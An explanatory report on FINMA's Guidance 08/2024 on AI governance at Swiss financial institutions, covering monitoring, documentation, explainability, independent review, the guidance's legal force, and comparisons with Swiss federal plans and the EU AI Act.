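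Human corrections can reveal some of what the index misses. For FINMA, monitoring includes analysing cases in which users ignored or changed an output, since these can point to weaknesses. If analysts keep reopening closures that involve property companies, the agent probably handles such cases badly. This works only if somebody reviews the closures carefully.

FINMA also assessed whether institutions consider in advance how to recognise and handle exceptions. The bank could decide, for example, that an alert with a missing client file always goes to an analyst. FINMA recommends considering fallback mechanisms in case an AI application develops in an undesirable direction and no longer meets its original objectives. The obvious fallback for the agent is to send all alerts back to the analysts. But a bank that cut its team after launch may no longer have enough people to read another 7,000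 alerts, and those who remain may be out of practice. The FSB also warns that returning to an earlier version of a model can be difficult or impossible.

### What the documentation covers

Some institutions had no central requirements for documentation, and some existing documents lacked detail or did not suit their readers. For material applications, FINMA assessed whether the documentation covers:

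- the purpose of the application
- how the institution selected and prepared the data, including the sources and the checks for integrity, correctness, appropriateness, relevance, bias and stability
- the choice of model
- performance measures
- assumptions and limitations
- tests and controls
- fallback solutions

FINMA also considered how institutions ensure that the application is robust, reliable and traceable, and whether they put it in an appropriate risk category, justify that choice and review it.

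An analyst who works with the agent needs to know which alerts it handles badly, but not the details of its training. An auditor needs enough detail to repeat the test on the 10,000 alerts and get the same result. Good documentation also protects the bank when the developers leave, because otherwise nobody may remember why they excluded certain data or chose a particular limit.

### How far anyone can explain the results

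FINMA found that people often could not understand, explain or reproduce the results of AI applications, and so could not assess them critically. It examined explainability in greater depth where institutions had to justify decisions to investors, clients, employees, the supervisory authority or the audit firm. A client who is refused a mortgage may be satisfied to hear that the decision would have been different if their debt were 15% lower, an example from Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. An audit firm needs to know whether the model's assessments are sound for all the bank's borrowers.

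An institution may also need an explanation in court. Oberson Abels cites a Swiss Federal Supreme Court case in which a bank liquidated a client's positions, leaving a negative balance, and had to prove the loss.

An institution can judge whether an application's results are plausible and robust by examining its drivers, the inputs that most affect the result, or its behaviour under different conditions. A bank may know that the amount is the agent's main driver and still not notice that the agent closes nearly every alert on payments just below 10,000 francs. Conversely, tests may show that the agent always passes on payments to a certain country, but not whether it reacts to the country or to the currency. The bank would find out only when somebody sends a payment there in another currency.

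Banks have established methods for identifying which inputs drive a conventional model's predictions. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) describes SHAP, which banks widely use in credit risk and anti-money-laundering work. SHAP divides a prediction into the contributions of the individual inputs. LIME fits a simpler model to cases close to the one being explained. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that explanations from both methods may not represent the model's actual decision, can change drastically after a small change in the data, and can be plausible but misleading. There is also no generally accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct.

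Language models make the problem harder because they readily explain their decisions. The bank can ask its agent why it closed an alert and get a fluent answer, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that this answer may not reflect how the model reached its conclusion.

The research since then is mixed. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models predicted the behaviour of other models, with and without those models' explanations of themselves. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, and for the best models they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. They evidently contain real information about how a model decides, but most of the wrong predictions stayed wrong. A bank could therefore use these explanations to look for weaknesses, but should not treat one as proof of why the agent closed a particular alert.

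Banks can also use a language model to explain another model, such as one that scores loans. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) tested whether language models could identify on their own which inputs mattered most in credit models. The language models' rankings generally agreed poorly with those from SHAP or logistic regression. The paper concludes that language models are better suited to putting an auditable ranking into words than to producing one themselves.

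Even that can go wrong. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) examined a credit-risk system that used a language model to turn such results into text. The system was built the way the literature recommends, but its text failed a minimal check of faithfulness. Since readers prefer these texts to tables of numbers, a wrong text can do more harm than a wrong table. The paper favours a separate step to verify the text before anyone relies on it.

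A bank that uses a language model for important decisions will find it easier to show how the model behaves than what drives it. FINMA's wording, "drivers of the applications or the behaviour", seems to allow the bank to show behaviour instead, though FINMA does not say that behavioural tests are always enough.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would allow some complex models that fall slightly short of explainability standards if they perform clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. As safeguards, they propose frequent tests of stability and repeatability, output monitoring, human oversight and circuit breakers, which automatically stop a model in extreme or unexpected situations. These are their own views, not an international standard, but CDBF's *Explainability of an AI system* describes their paper as particularly important in light of FINMA's guidance.

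The FSB took a similar approach in its consultation report. It thought limited explainability might be acceptable in some fraud detection, where a complex model can predict much better, but wanted more explainability for credit and insurance decisions that strongly affect customers. The final version is voluntary and, according to DIGIT, recommends explainable models where appropriate and additional controls where transparency is limited.

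The alert-closing agent falls in between. It resembles fraud detection, but the bank has to justify the agent's closures to FINMA and the audit firm. The bank could require the agent to cite the payment or document that supports each closure, much as Oberson Abels suggests for systems that answer from a collection of documents. An analyst can then check the closure without relying on the model, as VISCHER proposed.

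### Independent review

FINMA found that institutions did not always clearly separate the development of AI applications from their independent review. Only a few had qualified staff review the entire development process, and FINMA gives no figure. For material applications, FINMA assessed whether the review gave an objective, informed and unbiased opinion on whether a process was appropriate and reliable for that application. It also assessed whether the developers took the results into account. Oberson Abels lists a review of the whole development cycle as an expectation for every material application, but FINMA did not state this rule.

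Reviewers have good reason to examine the whole process, because the worst mistake may come before the model. Repeating the bank's test will only confirm that the agent misses 5%. If reviewers also ask how the bank identified the 200 suspicious alerts, they may discover that analysts barely checked long-standing clients and that the real miss rate is higher. The developers are badly placed to ask this because they chose the data and want the project to succeed.

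A small asset manager may have only one person who understands the model, and that person probably built it. The firm can hire an outside expert, as Oberson Abels suggests for technical and legal questions, and limit full reviews to its material applications. If that still costs too much, a simpler model that another employee can check may be the better choice.

Providers of closed models may refuse to tell buyers how the models work. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that supervisors disagree about how to handle this. US guidance from 2011 accepted that banks may have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking, and Japan's principles allow validation based on the best available information. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is much stricter and regards a third-party model as unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it.

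FINMA's guidance states no rule on this. A Swiss bank can at least have an independent reviewer run the purchased model on the bank's own past cases, vary the inputs and compare the results with those of a simple model. The bank should repeat these tests after each provider update, since the earlier results may no longer apply.

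## Legal force and Switzerland's sector-by-sector approach

FINMA's Guidance 08/2024 creates no legal duties, so a Swiss bank that keeps no AI inventory cannot violate it. The bank may still be breaking the law, because the statutes that govern it require proper organisation and risk control, even though they do not mention AI. FINMA may conclude that a bank with no overview of its AI meets neither requirement.

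### From statute to guidance

Parliament passes statutes, such as the Banking Act, and the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, adds more detailed rules in ordinances. FINMA may issue its own ordinances only with explicit authorisation, for example to settle technical details or regulate fast-changing areas. Statutes and ordinances both bind institutions directly.

According to FINMA's *Principle-based regulation*, circulars describe how FINMA interprets financial market law and create no rights or obligations beyond those already in the law. But they do bind FINMA, so a bank that follows a circular can rely on FINMA to keep to its published interpretation.

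FINMA explains that guidance, unlike ordinances and circulars, is "not a supervisory tool" and "does not have legal impact". Article 7 of the Financial Market Supervision Act lists only ordinances and circulars as FINMA's means of regulation. FINMA has to consult the industry before issuing or changing either, but it could publish Guidance 08/2024 without doing so.

This lack of legal force also disadvantages institutions, because a bank that implemented everything FINMA looked for in Guidance 08/2024 could not hold FINMA to the guidance as it could to a circular. FINMA has already said it will refine its expectations as it gains experience and international standards develop.

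### The duties behind the guidance

FINMA bases the guidance on existing requirements for governance and risk management, but the only legal provision it cites is the definition of operational risk in the Capital Adequacy Ordinance. The duties are set out in several laws. Under the Banking Act, a bank gets a licence only if its organisation suits its business, and the Banking Ordinance requires it to identify, limit and monitor its risks and to have an internal control system. The Insurance Supervision Act requires insurers to organise themselves so that they can identify, limit and monitor all their major risks. The Financial Institutions Act imposes similar duties on asset managers and fund management companies.

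These rules are broad enough to cover AI. If a bank lets an AI agent close money-laundering alerts and nobody checks whether it closes them correctly, FINMA can object that the bank isn't controlling an operational risk, even without a specific rule about agents. The Financial Market Supervision Act requires FINMA to restore compliance when an institution breaks financial market law or when FINMA finds other irregularities.

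Article 29 of the same Act requires institutions to give FINMA all the information and documents it needs for its work, which could include an AI inventory or the results of a model test. They must also report without delay any incident of substantial importance for supervision. A bank would probably have to report that its AI agent had wrongly closed hundreds of alerts about real money laundering, but not that its chatbot had once quoted the wrong opening hours. The Act sets no numerical threshold, so the bank has to judge the cases in between.

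Circular 2023/1 on operational risks and resilience is one of two circulars particularly relevant to AI. It took effect in January 2024 and explains what FINMA expects of banks on information technology, cyber risks, critical data and business continuity. An AI agent with access to client files and payment systems can raise all of these issues at once. Banks had until the start of 2026 to implement the part on operational resilience, meaning the ability to keep critical functions going during a disruption. The circular does not cover insurers, whose duties for such agents rest on other provisions.

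FINMA's outsourcing circular, 2018/3, covers insurers as well as banks. Circulars can change, so an institution should check FINMA's website for the current versions. FINMA moves superseded circulars to an archive on the site.

### Expected, observed and assessed

FINMA uses the verb "expects" only once in Guidance 08/2024, for the general expectation in the introduction. In the seven sections on individual topics, it mostly writes "observed" or "assessed".

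Some sentences in the guidance are closer to rules, but they are very general. FINMA wrote that institutions "must" take the materiality of their applications into account, "must" address the same risks in the same way, and "should" define their own criteria for risk classification. It used weaker verbs for the specific controls, such as an inventory, a threshold or an independent review.

An institution that treated the measures in FINMA's guidance as mere suggestions could be unprepared for an inspection. FINMA did introduce them as "examples of measures" that should help institutions manage their risks. This wording suggests that an institution may choose among them, and the guidance could be read as a collection of best practice.

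Others treat the guidance as a list of requirements. The consultancy Grant Thornton, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Sector*, calls it "FINMA Supervisory Circular 8/2024" and describes it as setting specific expectations. The name is wrong, since a circular would have gone through a consultation and would bind FINMA. A firm that mistakes the guidance for a circular may also buy controls it doesn't need.

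The most convincing reading is that the guidance isn't binding but shapes supervision. It shows what FINMA's supervisors look at when they judge whether an institution meets its legal duties. An institution may choose another solution if it can explain why that solution controls the risk equally well. For example, an asset manager with a single AI application might describe it on one page instead of building an inventory system. If FINMA disagreed and took action, it would have to show a breach of the law or some other irregularity, not just a departure from the guidance.

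Few institutions will want to test this, because they depend on FINMA for their licence and deal with it for years. Many will probably do what it appears to want. Peter V. Kunz, a law professor in Bern, raised the general problem in *FINMA-Regulierung(en)* (2018), whose subtitle contrasts the power of facts with the rule of law. According to the government's explanatory report on the *Verordnung zum Finanzmarktaufsichtsgesetz*, the ordinance that regulates how FINMA makes rules, politicians and the financial industry had repeatedly criticised FINMA's rule-making. The Federal Council rejected an earlier accusation that FINMA regulated too eagerly, though it acknowledged that FINMA had been unusually active with circulars in 2012 and 2013. It considered FINMA's powers appropriate partly because the law confines them to ordinances and circulars. That limit is less reassuring if FINMA can achieve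 much the same effect with guidance.

### Whether institutions can tell what is enough

Broad principles have an advantage over detailed rules when technology changes quickly. The risk factors in Guidance 08/2024 fit AI agents, although FINMA didn't mention agents by name. A detailed rulebook written in 2024 would probably have focused on chatbots. Principles also let a small insurer do less than a large bank. The business federation economiesuisse argues that existing laws can already address many AI questions, and it welcomed the government's decision to keep sector-specific rules.

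An institution can follow FINMA's guidance closely and still not know whether it has done enough. FINMA doesn't say how many errors are acceptable, how often to retest a model or how independent a reviewer has to be. It describes weaknesses in some detail but rarely a solution it found sufficient. Two similar banks could therefore spend very different amounts on the same risk.

FINMA could hardly set one error limit for all applications, because a 5% error rate may be acceptable for sorting post but not for blocking payments. But it could publish anonymised examples of controls that its inspectors considered adequate, and explain why. This would help small institutions most, since large ones can more easily afford specialists and have more contact with their supervisors. For now, unsure institutions can ask FINMA, which recommends early contact about AI in critical processes, though each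 answer may help only the institution that asked.

Published cases are of little help so far. In Guidance 08/2024, FINMA names no institution, does not say how many had each weakness and describes no enforcement proceedings. The law generally allows FINMA to publicize individual proceedings only if there is a particular supervisory need, so it could have ordered several banks to improve their AI controls without announcing it. Its inspections continue, and EconoTimes reported in December 2026 that FINMA is examining what information autonomous AI systems can access.

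### Guidance on digital fraud

FINMA used the same form again on 9 April 2026, when it published Guidance 02/2026 on digital fraud. The guidance was for banks and companies licensed under Article 1b of the Banking Act, which lets fintech firms accept deposits without a full banking licence. FINMA (2026) had surveyed 19 banks of different sizes at the end of 2025 and saw a need for action, particularly in managing operational risk and preventing money laundering.

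Digital fraudsters trick bank clients into giving up their money and use bank accounts to launder the proceeds. FINMA therefore wants risk management to cover all of a bank's business activities, including online account opening and unauthorised access to existing accounts. It presented its fraud guidance, like its AI guidance, as help in meeting existing requirements.

The law firm Kellerhals Carrard sees a change in FINMA's attitude to AI. Its *Vom Risikofaktor zum Rettungsanker* ("From risk factor to lifeline") argues that banks can hardly reach the standard of fraud detection that FINMA describes without more intelligent systems. In the firm's view, little has changed formally but a great deal has changed in substance, because AI is becoming part of the solution as well as a risk to control.

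The argument is plausible for a large bank, which processes too many payments for staff to examine each one. When money moves within seconds, a review the next morning is too late. Fixed rules, such as blocking every transfer above a certain amount, are fast but easy for criminals to learn. A small bank with few online payments might still manage with rules, delays and phone calls to clients. Kellerhals Carrard's term "paradigm shift" is also a little strong, since FINMA was already looking at AI in transaction monitoring in 2023.

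If the argument is right, the two notices can affect the same bank in turn. The bank buys an AI system to detect fraud, as FINMA wants, and then has to govern it carefully because the bank's compliance with the law depends partly on it. Neither notice has legal force, but together they could lead a small bank to spend a considerable amount on the system and its controls.

### The Federal Council's decision against a general AI act

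FINMA's approach fits the government's. On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council decided how Switzerland should regulate AI, aiming to strengthen the country as a place for innovation, protect fundamental rights and increase public trust. CMS's *Switzerland to ratify Europe's landmark AI Framework Convention* describes the approaches the government considered. One was to continue with rules for each sector, and another was to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The most ambitious would also have brought Swiss law into line with the EU's AI Act.

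The Federal Council chose ratification without a general AI act. It wants legal changes to be as sector-specific as possible, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. The decision drew on a survey of existing and planned sector rules by the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM). OFCOM found that sectors face similar problems with transparency, data protection and discrimination but give them different weight, which gives some support to both the general rules and the sector-specific changes.

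Switzerland signed the convention in Strasbourg on 27 March 2025. It mainly concerns public bodies and leaves states considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies. The law firm Homburger points out that the convention contains no specific prohibitions but requires states to assess whether they need any. The effect on a private bank will therefore depend mostly on how Switzerland implements it.

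The government planned to put a draft law out for consultation by the end of 2026, but on 28 October 2026 the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM, 2026) gave spring 2027 as the new date. The draft is to contain rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. OFCOM's announcement gives transport, energy, health and media as examples of sectors but does not mention finance.

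The new law's provisions on non-discrimination could matter to banks and insurers even without a chapter on finance, because Swiss law still has no general ban on discrimination between private parties. They might settle what counts as unjustified discrimination when a model refuses somebody a loan, but only if they cover private lenders as well as public bodies.

Alongside the law, the government is preparing non-binding measures, such as industry standards and voluntary commitments. OFCOM has already published a guide that helps associations and companies write their own AI codes, with sample text at three levels of detail. A banking association could use it to answer some of the practical questions that FINMA leaves open.

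### The EU AI Act

The EU has gone further and passed a general law that sorts uses of AI by risk. High-risk uses include assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risks and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Providers of such systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, and companies that use them also have duties. Most violations of these duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

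FINMA wrote that AI "is not a high-risk application per se". The EU does not treat all AI as high-risk either, but its legislator has drawn up a list of high-risk uses, while in Switzerland each institution classifies its own applications and FINMA checks the result. The resulting classifications can differ considerably.

| Use of AI | On the EU's high-risk list? | What could make it high-risk under FINMA's factors |
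|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring of individuals | Yes | Strong effect on clients |
| Credit scoring of companies | No | Possible large losses for the bank |
| Pricing of individual life or health insurance | Yes | Strong effect on clients, personal data |
| Pricing of car insurance | No | Large number of retail clients |
| Closing money-laundering alerts | No | Legal duty, high autonomy |

The alert-closing agent may be the most dangerous application in the table, but it isn't on the EU's high-risk list. FINMA's approach can cover it because FINMA's list of factors is open-ended. But a Swiss bank can also give its credit model a low rating to save money, possibly without anyone noticing until an inspection. An EU bank has much less freedom to do this. A listed system that performs only a minor task can be exempt from the high-risk category, but not if it profiles individuals, as credit scoring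 does.

The EU AI Act covers a Swiss company if it offers an AI system on the EU market, uses one at an establishment in the EU, or runs one in Switzerland whose output is used in the EU. The Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH) advises Swiss organisations to take this reach into account whatever rules Switzerland adopts. The Act applies, for example, if a bank in Zurich uses AI to score applicants for its subsidiary in Frankfurt. It is less clear whether the Act applies when a German resident applies directly to the bank in Zurich and the bank makes the decision in Switzerland.

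In June 2026, the EU Council gave final approval to changes that simplify the Act, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The duties for credit scoring and the other listed uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. A Swiss bank with EU business could use the extra time to build one set of controls for both the EU and FINMA, since the EU's requirements on data, testing and documentation overlap heavily with what FINMA assesses.

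### FINMA's own use of AI

FINMA has some of the same weaknesses it finds in banks. The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Audit of the use of artificial intelligence in supervision* (2025) found that most of FINMA's AI systems were still prototypes, although it had set up a unit for new supervisory technology in 2018. Some already helped with data preparation and preliminary analysis. FINMA had an AI strategy but no established framework for designing trustworthy systems, and it did not systematically check the systems it used for transparency, reliability or non-discrimination. It also had no structured way to measure whether they were worth their cost. The auditors nevertheless considered the foundation promising. Swissinfo reported that FINMA's chair told a newspaper in August 2026 that FINMA was improving its internal AI applications.
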